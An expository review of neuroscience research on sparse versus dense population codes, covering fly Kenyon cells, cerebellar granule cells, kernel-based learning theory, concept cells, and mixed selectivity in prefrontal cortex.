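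Neurons with too few inputs can't all be wired differently. The fly has roughly 50 types of odor input and 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain. With two inputs per cell, only 1,225 combinations are possible, so some cells must have the same inputs. With seven, almost 100 million combinations are possible, and two random cells share about one input on average. With 25, there are even more combinations, but two random cells share half of their inputs on average, which makes their activity more correlated.

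Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that dimension peaks at small numbers of connections, close to the numbers anatomists count in both circuits. This result holds when the connections into the layer aren't trained on the task, but dense wiring is better when supervised learning can change them.

The benefits of an expansion layer may not all come from sparse activity. In a model of the cerebellum, *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* compared sparsely and densely wired networks. Sparse wiring made learning faster, but the expansion layer made activity sparser by a similar amount under both kinds of wiring. The faster learning must therefore have had another cause, probably the decorrelation mentioned in the title.

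### Mixing two sources of information

Some tasks are impossible for a linear readout without an intermediate layer. Suppose an animal should respond to a circle only in a red room and to a square only in a blue room. If some neurons signal only the shape and others only the room, the readout adds a contribution from the shape to a contribution from the room. The two combinations that call for a response include each shape and each room once, and so do the two that don't. The readout's sums for each pair therefore add up to the same total, so no threshold can separate one pair from the other.

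A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity solves the problem because its response to a combination isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. *Assignment 8*, a Zuckerman Institute course exercise, builds the simplest kind, which is on only when two particular input neurons, one from each source, are both on.

In 2013 Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi showed that random connections are enough to distinguish combinations of inputs, without a neuron designed for each combination. In their model, separate populations represent two sources, such as a stimulus and its context, each of which can be in one of several states. Randomly connected neurons receive input from both populations and apply a threshold. A linear readout then has to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each combination of states and still give it when noise alters the input.

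Two sources with ten states each give 100 combinations, but the inputs vary along only 18 independent directions, nine for each source. Cover's count from the previous section doesn't apply directly, because the input patterns are far from general position. The random layer can spread the same combinations over as many as 99 directions.

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi then compared how well dense and sparse mixing layers support discrimination and generalization. Discrimination is easier when the layer's responses to two combinations that share a source are farther apart. If each source has 50 input units, such combinations differ in about 25 of the 100 units, a normalized distance of 0.5. This distance grows to 0.67 in a dense mixing layer and 0.88 in a sparse one (*f* = 0.01). The dense layer generalizes better because its responses to noisy versions of a single combination stay closer together.

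The coding level, the fraction of inputs to which each mixing neuron responds, sets the balance between discriminability and generalizability. The best level depends on the task, but it was close to 0.1 in all the realistic cases analyzed. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* likewise treats random mixing as a code with high discriminability and low generalizability.

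### When sparseness stops paying

Babadi and Sompolinsky worked with clusters instead of combinations. As Mao and Ryali describe the model, each cluster has a random binary center that represents something such as an odor, and the other members are copies of the center with some bits flipped by noise. Each cluster gets a random yes-or-no label, and a readout learns the labels with a Hebbian rule.

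The trade-off for such a readout takes a simple form. Suppose it learns from the centers of *P* clusters and then meets a noisy version of one of them. The memory of the right cluster produces a signal, which noise weakens by a factor of 1 − δ, where δ is the distance between the noisy version and its center in the expansion layer. The other clusters produce interference, and the interference is smaller when the code has more dimensions. Together these give

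$$\text{SNR}^2 \approx \frac{(1-\delta)^2\,D}{P}$$

where SNR is the size of the signal relative to the interference. Lowering *f* increases *D*, which helps, and increases δ, which hurts. The next table uses this formula for 30 clusters, 100 input units and 1,000 expansion neurons.

| Code | Dimension | Errors with 10% of inputs flipped | Errors with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, no expansion | 100 | 7.2% | 14% |
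| *f* = 0.5 | about 200 | 6.5% | 15% |
| *f* = 0.1 | about 455 | 2.3% | 10% |
| *f* = 0.05 | about 650 | 1.5% | 10% |
| *f* = 0.01 | about 930 | 2.0% | 16% |

A dense expansion barely improves recognition, because it amplifies the noise enough to cancel almost all the benefit of the extra dimensions. A moderately sparse expansion cuts errors by more than two-thirds at the lower noise level. At the higher noise level, the sparsest code does worse than no expansion. Sompolinsky reports the same overall pattern for random weights, with errors that are high when the code is very sparse, fall to a minimum as it becomes denser, and then rise slowly.

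The best fraction of active neurons also depends on the size of the layer. With 10,000 expansion neurons and 10 percent of inputs flipped, the formula gives an optimum of about 0.005, because sparse activity can add more dimensions in a larger layer. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi's figure of 0.1 is therefore a good guide for circuits like the ones they modeled, but not for all circuits.

A larger layer reduces errors but can't eliminate them. At *f* = 0.1 and the lower noise level, the error rate falls from 2.3 percent with 1,000 neurons to about 0.3 percent with an unlimited number. Sompolinsky found that errors on noisy inputs leveled off as the layer grew, although he had expected them to reach zero. Better training of the readout did not change this, and errors also leveled off with support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin.

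These results apply to yes-or-no answers. For continuous outputs such as smooth movements, *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that the best code is substantially denser.

### Synapses that learn the clusters

Random weights amplify noise because they have no relation to the clusters. Babadi and Sompolinsky address this by making the synapses into the expansion layer reflect the clusters. They assign each cluster a random sparse pattern in that layer and use a Hebbian rule to link the cluster's center to the pattern. An input near the center then drives the assigned neurons far above the threshold and leaves the others far below it, so small changes in the input no longer push many neurons across.

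Synapses that encode the clusters can make the expansion layer much more robust to noise than random synapses do. Take 30 clusters, 100 inputs and 1,000 expansion neurons again, with 50 neurons active at a time. When noise flips 10 percent of the inputs, a layer with random synapses loses about 25 of its 50 active neurons and gains about as many wrong ones. With synapses that encode the clusters, fewer than one neuron in the whole layer is in the wrong state on average.

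Sparse activity now reduces noise instead of amplifying it. Each expansion neuron is now a trained readout that should be active for only a few clusters, so fewer stored associations interfere with one another. If half the neurons were active for each cluster, about 7 percent of the neurons would be in the wrong state, compared with less than 0.1 percent at a coding level of 0.05. The previous section described the same benefit for sparse readouts, but here it occurs one layer earlier.

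Mao and Ryali object, however, that the method assumes knowledge of every cluster's center, which is in some ways more detailed than knowing the labels. They also note that as the number of clusters grows, the expanded patterns come to overlap as badly as they do with random weights. *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* points out that nobody had explained how synapses could form this structure while learning from noisy inputs.

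### Where the noise enters

Some researchers describe sparse codes as unusually resistant to noise. *Avoiding Catastrophe*, for example, cites several studies that found them more robust than dense ones, including work by Ahmad and Hawkins. The apparent contradiction arises partly because studies add noise in different places.

The detectors in Ahmad and Hawkins's example from the previous section need only 15 of their 30 inputs, so a detector still works if noise in the sparse layer silences half of them. But if a random expansion produces the sparse pattern, it can amplify modest noise in its own inputs beyond what the detector tolerates. Flipping 5 percent of the expansion's inputs leaves about 60 percent of the active neurons on, and the detector responds about nine times in ten. Flipping 10 percent leaves about 45 percent on, and the detector responds fewer than four times in ten.

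Noise can also enter at the readout. *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* simulated networks that had to respond to particular pairs of stimuli. Sparser networks had more selective neurons, but their decisions were unreliable. So few neurons fired that downstream cells could not distinguish this firing from random background activity.

*Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* found that some neurons respond to an odor on nearly every trial and others only occasionally. In the paper's models, this difference comes from noise inside central circuits rather than in the sensory input. Reliable cells tend to respond to both of two similar odors. Unreliable cells overlap less in their responses, so they can help tell the odors apart, but only after many training trials.

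*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the brain region that contains the Kenyon cells, applies the argument against local codes to flies. If only one Kenyon cell represented each odor, a fly would miss an odor whenever that cell failed to respond. Natural odors are also mixtures that vary from one encounter to the next, so some overlap between their response patterns is useful.

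### A causal test in flies

In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) traced much of the sparseness of Kenyon cell activity to the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, a single cell in each half of the fly's brain. Kenyon cells excite the APL neuron, which inhibits them in return, so strong activity in the layer limits itself. The researchers could therefore make the code denser and test how that affected memory.

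They used a protein that blocks a neuron's output above about 30 °C but has little effect at lower temperatures. Their genetic method switched on production of the protein at random, so that flies with the same genes and upbringing had it in both APL neurons, one or neither. They tested 694 flies individually, and the experimenter did not know which group a fly belonged to until its brain was dissected afterward.

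Each fly first chose between two odors, one at each end of a small chamber. It then received electric shocks while exposed to one of them and chose again five minutes later. The researchers measured learning as the increase, from before to after training, in the time the fly spent on the side with the unpunished odor. The similar odors were two mixtures of the same chemicals, isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. For the dissimilar pair, the researchers replaced the 1:4 mixture with δ-decalactone, which activates the fly's odor receptors much less and in an unrelated pattern.

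Imaging confirmed that, with the APL neuron silent, each mixture activated more Kenyon cells and the patterns for the two mixtures became more correlated. The response to δ-decalactone did not become significantly less sparse, and its correlation with the response to the 4:1 mixture did not change.

The flies' behavior showed the same split between similar and dissimilar odors. The main comparison covered 265 flies in eight groups of 16 to 55. At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked were worse at telling the similar mixtures apart than flies with neither blocked, but at 21 °C they were not (*P* = 0.0012 for the interaction between temperature and the block). For the dissimilar pair, the block made no detectable difference (*P* = 0.53), although heat reduced learning in all groups. The block's effect depended significantly on how similar the odors were (*P* = 0.009). Flies with only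 one APL neuron blocked were slightly worse on the similar pair, but not significantly.

This is good evidence that inhibition by the APL neuron helps flies distinguish similar odors. The block probably didn't cause a general failure of learning, because flies trained on the dissimilar pair could still smell the odors, feel the shocks and form a memory. But it increased the number of active cells, the strength of their responses and the correlation between odors together. Lin and colleagues argue that sparseness matters only because it lowers the correlation. The dissimilar pair supports this, since flies still learned even though the punished mixture had a denser code there too. They accept that the defect could have another cause, and say a definitive test would require switching on chosen groups of Kenyon cells of different sizes and overlaps, which was not possible at the time. The block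 also lasted through training and testing, so we can't tell from the results whether it impaired storing memories or recalling them.

The flies met the same clean odors in training and testing, so the experiment tested discrimination rather than robustness to noise. It also did not test a code sparser than the natural one.

Other groups had made a milder change, reducing the APL neuron's production of its inhibitory transmitter. This increased Kenyon cell responses and, in some experiments, improved learning of dissimilar odors. Lin and colleagues repeated the change and found that it raised activity only modestly and left sparseness unchanged. They suggest that slightly stronger responses make a memory easier to retrieve while the patterns for different odors stay distinct. They think a full block raises activity so much that the patterns for similar odors become hard to tell apart.

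## Why do some tasks favour denser codes?

Flies recognize odors with a sparse code, but the cerebellum, for which Marr and Albus first proposed sparse expansion, often appears to use a dense one. One explanation is that they learn different kinds of tasks. A fly learning which odors are punished needs only a yes-or-no output for each odor, while guiding an arm requires an output that changes smoothly with the arm's position and speed.

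### Busier granule cells than the theory predicted

In Marr's and Albus's models, mossy fibers bring signals about the body and its surroundings to the granule cells. The granule cells re-encode these signals for the Purkinje cells, which act as trainable readouts, and climbing fibers supply the training signal. Humans have about 250 million mossy fibers, more than 50 billion granule cells and about 15 million Purkinje cells, according to Sanger, Yamashita and Kawato's *Expansion coding and computation in the cerebellum* (2020). They write that the theory originally predicted, among other things, that only a few granule cells are active at a time and that the activity patterns for different states barely overlap.

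Recordings of cerebellar granule cells have often shown denser activity than predicted. According to Sanger and colleagues, imaging has sometimes found close to half of the cells active at once. In *Widespread State-Dependent Shifts in Cerebellar Activity in Locomoting Mice*, Ozden, Dombeck and colleagues (2012) imaged mice on a floating ball and saw activity rise across the granule cell layer when the animals ran. The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes dense and redundant responses during several other behaviors.

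Some of this density may come from the imaging method. The dyes respond over hundreds of milliseconds, while a granule cell combines its inputs over 10 to 30 milliseconds, so cells that fire at different moments can look active together. Measured density also depends on what counts as active. In a cerebellum-like structure of electric fish, over 90 percent of granule cells receive a signal when the fish emits an electrical pulse, but only about 20 percent fire, according to *Motor context dominates output from purkinje cell functional regions*. Even 20 percent is well above the fraction of Kenyon cells active in the fly.

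### A layer with an adjustable threshold

Marjorie Xie, Samuel Muscinelli, Kameron Harris and Ashok Litwin-Kumar proposed in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) that the best coding level depends on the task. Their expansion layer computes

$$h = \phi(Jx-\theta)$$

Here *x* lists the task variables, such as the angles of an arm's joints, and *J* holds random weights from these variables to the granule cells. The function φ turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. All the cells share the threshold θ, which sets the coding level. A linear readout then learns the task by least squares.

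For random categorization, Xie and colleagues gave the network 1,000 random patterns of 50 variables, each with a random yes-or-no label, and tested it on slightly noisy copies. The best coding level was below 0.1 and stayed there when they changed the number of patterns, the noise or the number of variables. This agrees with the classical optimum for noisy categories in the previous section.

The other family of tasks had continuous answers. The network was trained on the values of a smooth random function at 30 points on a sphere and had to predict its values at new points. A length scale γ set how quickly the function varied. Values at two points a distance γ apart had a correlation of about 0.6. The best coding level was much higher for slowly varying functions than for quickly varying ones, and the difference was largest when there were few training examples.

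Dimension can't explain this result, because a denser code has a lower dimension whatever the task, yet it did better on slowly varying functions. The two tests also require different kinds of generalization. A noisy copy is always close to a training pattern, but a new point on the sphere may lie well between the training points, so the readout has to interpolate between them.

### How overlap becomes a guess about the answer

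How a readout interpolates between the inputs it was trained on depends on which neurons different inputs share. Suppose each input is a compass direction, and each neuron is active only for directions within a fixed range centred on its preferred direction. This range is 180 degrees wide at a coding level of 0.5 and 36 degrees at 0.1.

Suppose the readout is trained on one example, in which the correct output for north is 1. Training raises the weights on the neurons active for north, which also changes the output for every direction that shares some of those neurons.

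| Distance from north | Change in the answer, *f* = 0.5 | Change in the answer, *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 18° | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 |

A dense code favours input-output rules that give similar answers even for fairly distant directions, while a sparse code favours similar answers only for close neighbours. This tendency to favour some rules over others is called an inductive bias.

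The kernel expresses these overlaps as a function of two inputs:

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{M}\,h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

where *M* is the number of neurons. For on-or-off neurons, it is the fraction of the population that is active for both inputs. With many training examples, the readout's answer to a new input is a weighted combination of the training answers, and the code affects the weights only through this kernel. Two populations with entirely different neurons but the same overlaps would therefore learn the same thing.

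### Slow waves and fast waves

Any target function of compass direction is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on around the circle. These waves are the kernel's modes, and each has an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the population's activity carries it. The central result of *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) is that modes with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn.

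Each wave's eigenvalue for the compass is proportional to the square of the wave's average over the range of directions that activates one neuron. Consider first a neuron that responds to 180 degrees and is centered on the peak of each wave. For a wave that repeats once, this range covers only the upper half of the wave, and the average is 0.64 of the peak height. A wave that repeats three times fits one and a half cycles into the same range. The positive and negative parts of a full cycle cancel, so the average has a size of only 0.21, and the slow wave's eigenvalue is nine times the fast wave's. A neuron that responds to 36 degrees covers too little of either wave for much to cancel. The averages are 0.98 and 0.86, and the slow wave's eigenvalue is only 1.31 times the fast wave's.

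Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in their layer, where the modes are the equivalents of these waves on a sphere. They calculate the error on new inputs as

$$\text{Error} = C_1\sum_\alpha\left(\frac{c_\alpha}{C_2+\lambda_\alpha}\right)^2$$

where *c*<sub>α</sub> is the amount of mode α in the target. A large eigenvalue makes a mode's contribution to the error small. The constants depend on the kernel and the number of training examples, *P*, but not on the target. If the readout fits its training data exactly, *C*₂ is the number that satisfies

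$$\sum_\alpha \frac{\lambda_\alpha}{\lambda_\alpha+C_2} = P$$

In Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, each term of this sum is a mode's learnability, the share of that mode that the readout recovers on average. Writing it as *L*<sub>α</sub>, the other constant is

$$C_1 = \frac{P\,C_2^2}{P-\sum_\alpha L_\alpha^2}$$

Consider a small example with only the slow and fast waves above, where the fast wave's eigenvalue is 1 and there is one training example. For the dense code, *C*₂ is 3, because 9/12 + 1/4 = 1, and *C*₁ is 24. If the target is the slow wave alone, with *c* = 1, the error is 24/(3 + 9)², or about 0.17. A readout that always answered zero would have an error of 1.

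| Coding level | λ, slow | λ, fast | *C*₂ | *C*₁ | Error on a slow target | Error on a fast target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 24 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.15 | 2.64 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

(One example is too few for the formula to be accurate, but the errors are the same with 100 slow modes, 100 fast modes and 100 examples.)

The dense code has less than half the sparse code's error on the slow target. On the fast target it does worse than a readout that has learned nothing, because it treats most of the fast variation in its data as slow variation. For a target that mixes the two, the dense code has the lower error only if the slow wave makes up more than about 77 percent of the target's power (its average squared value).

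More data narrows the gap between the dense and sparse codes. In the version with 200 modes, the error on a slow target falls to 0.03 for the dense code and 0.20 for the sparse one after 150 examples. After 200 examples, both errors fall to zero if the data have no noise. This fits the finding that coding level mattered most when training examples were scarce.

Random categories are like the fast target because each label is independent of the others, so the answer can flip from one pattern to the next. Xie and colleagues find that fast modes account for most of the error. The earlier theories described this situation correctly, but it is only one case of the more general theory. The dimension and noise used to predict performance in those earlier theories can be calculated from the kernel.

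### A fixed budget for learning

In the example, the learnabilities of the slow and fast modes are 0.75 and 0.25 for the dense code, and 0.53 and 0.47 for the sparse one. Both pairs add up to 1, the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues prove that when the readout fits its data exactly, total learnability over a complete set of modes always equals the number of examples. Changing the coding level can therefore only move learnability from some modes to others, so no code is best for every target.

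The error formula is an approximation, but a good one in practice. Canatar and colleagues tested their version on images of handwritten digits, and it closely predicted the learning curves for telling 0 from 1 and 8 from 9. Telling 0 from 1 took fewer examples, although the eigenvalues for the two problems were very similar. The easier problem had more of its target in the modes with large eigenvalues, which they call better task-model alignment.

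None of this means that a sparse code is incapable of representing a smooth function. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* proves that a linear readout of a sparse random expansion can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided that the layer is large enough. For inputs with *d* variables, *k* active neurons and *m* neurons in total, and with *k* not too small, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to

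$$\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{1/(d-1)}$$

With four variables, halving this bound at a fixed *k* requires a layer eight times as large. The bound even improves as the code becomes sparser, because each neuron then responds to a smaller region in which the function hardly changes. But the bound assumes that every readout weight is already correct, and when a neuron responds to a smaller region, fewer examples are available to train its weight. Dense codes do better on smooth tasks because they need less data.

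### Arms, odors, electric fish and eyes

Xie and colleagues then modeled four behaviors that depend on the cerebellum or similar structures.

| Model | What the readout learns | Coding levels that work well |
|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | How far the hand will move in the next 0.2 seconds | Much higher than for random categories |
| Fly odor learning | Whether an odor is good or bad | Below 0.1 |
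| Electric fish | A signal that cancels the fish's sensation of its own pulse | Fairly high, with little gain beyond a certain level |
| Eye reflex | How a Purkinje cell's firing depends on head velocity | A wide range, including sparse codes |

The arm model's inputs are the joints' angles, speeds and turning forces, and small changes in them usually produce small changes in where the hand goes. The fly model learns arbitrary labels for random odors, and its optimal sparsity is consistent with the sparse activity of real Kenyon cells.

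The electric fish allows a more direct comparison with biology because Xie and colleagues could use an existing, detailed model of its granule cells. The coding level estimated from measurements was close to the point where making the code denser stopped helping much. One such match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that evolution or learning tuned the coding level for the task.

Control of movement doesn't always call for a dense code. The eye reflex that keeps vision steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head has a target made of two straight lines that meet at a bend, and a sparse code can learn it well. *Sensorimotor transformation via sparse coding* (2015) reports that sparse codes beat dense ones on both training and test data in a model of visually guided wrist movements. The kernel theory could explain that result if the wrist task's correct outputs change quickly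 between postures, but knowing that a task involves movement isn't enough to tell whether its target changes slowly or quickly.

Other features of the circuit seem to affect every task in the same way. For example, giving each granule cell only a few inputs worked well for both slow and fast targets, except in a layer where every mossy fiber carried just one task variable. There, such sparse wiring made performance much worse because many granule cells received nearly the same mixture.

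### The case against sparse coding

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, challenged the near-consensus that sparse codes are better. They argued that the benefits of sparse codes come with drawbacks, above all a lower capacity for generalization. In their view, silent synapses (connections with no effect on the receiving cell) and inhibitory neurons could provide the fast learning and large memory that others credited to sparseness. A less sparse code with these features would then generalize better. They also doubted the experimental evidence for sparse coding. Jörntell called the conclusions controversial in Lund University's announcement of the paper.

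Henrik Jörntell later reviewed the paper by Xie and colleagues. In the published exchange, he agreed that sparse codes speed up the learning of random stimuli but did not accept that they improve it, because making a code sparser removes information. Xie and colleagues replied that they measure errors on new inputs, not speed, and that sparse codes give the fewest errors when the categories are random. For smooth targets, their results support Spanne and Jörntell's complaint about generalization. The disagreement is largely about which tasks the cerebellum faces. Jörntell objected that nobody has seen random inputs like those of the categorization task in a behaving mammal's cerebellum.

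Jörntell's other main objection was to the random wiring. Mossy fibers that carry similar information end close together, and some recordings suggest that granule cells pass on their inputs without recombining them. Spanne and Jörntell (2013) had earlier argued in *Processing of Multi-dimensional Sensorimotor Information in the Spinal and Cerebellar Neuronal Circuitry* that even the cerebellum has too few granule cells for random recombination to be a good strategy. Xie and colleagues answered that wiring can be orderly across large regions and still be mixed among the inputs to a single Purkinje cell. They added that slowly varying tasks don't require recombination.

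That last answer makes the theory harder to test by recording alone, because both mixed and unmixed granule cells would fit it. In *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry*, Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues (2026) imaged neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum while animals learned two skills with a shared temporal structure. Within each skill, granule cells kept the cortex's low-dimensional pattern of activity instead of expanding it. Marr and Albus would not have expected this, but under the newer theory a smooth task would need it.

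Changing the coding level directly would be a stronger test. In a 2022 experiment cited by Xie and colleagues, Fleming and colleagues blocked inhibition of granule cells. The cells' activity became denser, and the animals did worse at learning to blink in response to a signal. Like the result of blocking the APL neuron in flies, this supports sparse codes for telling stimuli apart. The theory also predicts that making a dense code sparser should harm smooth movements, but Xie and colleagues cite no experiment that tests this.

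### Where the theory applies

The results come from codes in which at most half of the neurons are active, since experiments rarely find denser ones. The theory also covers denser codes, but the trend doesn't continue past half. A compass neuron that is on for 70 percent of directions is the inverse of one that is on for the other 30 percent, so the two carry every wave equally strongly. The graded neurons in the Xie model have nearly the same symmetry, and coding levels of *f* and 1 − *f* perform about equally well.

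The calculations also assume a very large layer with random weights, one threshold for all cells, and inputs that spread evenly over a sphere. Some of these assumptions seem harmless. The best coding level still depended on the task when Xie and colleagues used spiking neurons, or a readout that learned gradually from its errors. Different thresholds for different cells could matter more, and they leave that case open. Weights that adapt to the inputs, like those of a sparse autoencoder, would change the kernel in ways that a single coding level doesn't capture. (Language models may represent some continuous quantities too, which a later section on explanations takes up.)

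The theory also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. For the arm, the test inputs are new combinations of angles, speeds and forces, but only from the range the readout trained on. The theory doesn't cover distribution shift, such as a sudden switch to much faster movements. The broad overlaps of a dense code would carry what the readout had learned further into the new range, which would help if the same smooth rule held there and hurt if it didn't.

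## Does a usable population code need one concept per neuron?

A code can be sparse even if its individual neurons are hard to interpret. In a random expansion layer with a high threshold, only a few neurons are active at once, but each responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs. By contrast, some neurons in the human brain appear to respond to a single recognizable person or thing.

### Concept cells

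In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe of epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. Some neurons fired for very different pictures of the same person, landmark or object, and a few also fired for the written name. The best-known neuron responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to Nautilus' *Finding the concept that is Jennifer Aniston in my brain*, other patients had neurons that responded to Halle Berry, Oprah Winfrey, Luke Skywalker or Yoda.

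Quian Quiroga later named these neurons concept cells. They resemble the grandmother cell, an older, hypothetical idea of a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, but a concept cell can respond to more than one thing, as the Davidson Institute's *What are Jennifer Aniston neurons in the brain* explains. A one-to-one code is also unlikely because researchers find these cells while recording from only a tiny sample of the region's neurons and showing each patient a limited set of pictures. If only one neuron in the region responded to Aniston, an electrode would almost never land next to it, so many neurons probably respond to her. And a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred probably also responds to other things the patient knows but wasn't shown.

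Quian Quiroga and colleagues describe the code as both sparse and invariant. A neuron that fired for only one photograph of Aniston would be sparser than a concept cell, but it would be much less useful for recognizing her.

### Selectivity can grow without sparser activity

DiCarlo and Rust (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, found nearly identical sparseness in macaque visual area V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage of visual processing. In both areas, the average neuron gave more than half of its peak response to about 10 percent of natural images. IT neurons were more selective for particular combinations of visual features, which alone could make their activity sparser. But they were also more tolerant, meaning that they kept responding when those features moved or changed size.

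For example, suppose a neuron responds to a feature that appears at a certain place in 10 percent of images. If a later neuron needs two such features together, and they occur independently, it responds to only 1 percent of images. If it then accepts that combination at any of ten places, it responds to about 10 percent again. It is about as sparse as the first neuron, but what it detects is much more useful for recognizing an object.

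DiCarlo and Rust found that, within each area, sparser neurons were more selective for combinations but less tolerant. But in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, sparser neurons kept their preferences among shapes better when the shapes changed size (a correlation of 0.55). The findings may differ because tolerance can mean either responding equally strongly at different sizes or keeping the same preferences. For example, a neuron might respond much less to a small star than to a large one but still prefer stars to circles at both sizes.

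A more recent paper, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, also describes visual neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse, and cites evidence that sparseness doesn't increase from the primary visual cortex to V4. Some of the neurons it describes carry information about two features, one that raises their firing and another that lowers it.

### An exclusive-or task

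Giving each neuron one simple concept can prevent a linear readout from solving a task, such as the earlier one with circles and squares in colored rooms. That task follows an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, in which the answer depends on how two variables combine and neither variable helps by itself. In one such task for monkeys, a blue square or green diamond leads to a reward, but a blue diamond or green square doesn't.

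Suppose one neuron fires for blue and another for square. A linear readout can't solve the task from these two alone, because its outputs for the two rewarded combinations add up to the same total as its outputs for the other two. Adding a neuron that fires only for blue squares would help, but adding one that sums "blue" and "square" (linear mixed selectivity) wouldn't, because the readout can already form that sum.

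| Combination | Reward | "Blue" | "Square" | Mixed neuron | Blue + square − 2 × mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green diamond | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green square | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The readout can now predict a reward whenever its sum is below 0.5.

With two binary variables, a linear readout of purely selective neurons can compute all of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules except XOR and its opposite. With three variables, it can compute 104 of 256 rules, and with four, only 1,882 of 65,536. If there is a neuron for every complete combination of values, the readout can compute every rule.

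Concept cells and mixed selectivity are not strict opposites, because whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables a researcher starts with. A neuron that fires only for the two rewarded combinations of color and shape is nonlinearly mixed in terms of color and shape, but pure in terms of whether reward is coming.

### Mixed neurons in a memory task

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for such mixtures in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and flexible behavior. They analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. Depending on the version of the task, the monkeys then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right order. The objects came from a set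 of four, which allows 12 possible sequences, or 24 conditions across the two versions.

Many neurons responded to combinations of the task version and the objects. Rigotti and colleagues tested how much information these combined responses carried by removing single-neuron selectivity from the data. For example, they altered the responses so that each neuron fired equally on average in both versions of the task. A decoder could still identify the version the monkey was doing from the whole population.

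A decoder can tell the two versions apart even if every neuron has the same average activity in both. A neuron can fire more in the first version for some sequences and more in the second for others, so a decoder can first identify the combination of version and sequence, then tell which version it belongs to. A single weighted sum of the neurons can't do this, because its average is also the same in both versions. Someone who checked only each neuron's average for the two versions would wrongly conclude that the population had no information about them.

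The researchers also counted how many yes-or-no rules a linear readout could apply to the conditions, and used the count as a measure of dimension. With pure or linearly mixed neurons, the 24 conditions can vary along at most seven independent directions: one for the task version and three for each position in the sequence. With nonlinear mixing, they can vary along as many as 23. The dimension in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex was high when they answered correctly and fell when they made errors, although a decoder could still identify the objects on those error trials.

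This suggests that the monkeys needed the combinations and not just the separate facts. It is only a correlation, since a lapse of attention, for example, could both lower the dimension and cause the error. However, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 percent less information about the XOR of the cues on error trials. The mice took about as long on those trials as on correct ones, and their errors were scattered among correct trials, so a general loss of interest is a less likely explanation.

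### A readout that works in new conditions

When a code has a separate direction for every combination, what a readout learns about some combinations may not apply to the others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) developed a test for this in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They train a linear decoder to report a variable in some conditions, then test it in conditions it wasn't trained on. For example, they train it to tell two contexts apart using only rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded trials. They average the accuracy over all the ways of choosing the training and test conditions, and call the result cross-condition generalization performance. If it is significantly better than for randomly placed response patterns, they say the variable is represented in an abstract format.

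This test is stricter than the usual one, which trains a decoder on some trials from every condition and tests it on other trials from the same conditions. A decoder can pass the usual test by learning each condition separately.

Passing the stricter test doesn't require neurons that each represent one variable. In this example, both neurons respond to context and to reward:

| Condition | Neuron A | Neuron B | 2A − B |
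|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, no reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Context 1, reward | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Context 2, no reward | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Context 2, reward | 16 | 12 | 20 |

A decoder trained only on the two rewarded conditions can learn to threshold 2A − B at 15. It then works equally well on the unrewarded conditions, because changing the context has the same effect on the two neurons whether or not there is a reward.

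The four response patterns form a square, so a linear readout can't solve XOR with them. If a third neuron fires twice in the last condition and is silent in the rest, the patterns no longer lie in one plane, and a linear readout can solve XOR. A decoder trained to identify the context on rewarded trials would give this neuron some weight, but would still identify the context on unrewarded trials. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of such distortions allows both XOR and this kind of generalization.

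They then tested recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The right action and the reward for each image depended on which of two hidden contexts was in effect, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After seeing one image following a switch, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had learned that the rules changed together. The four images and two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers tested a decoder on every split.

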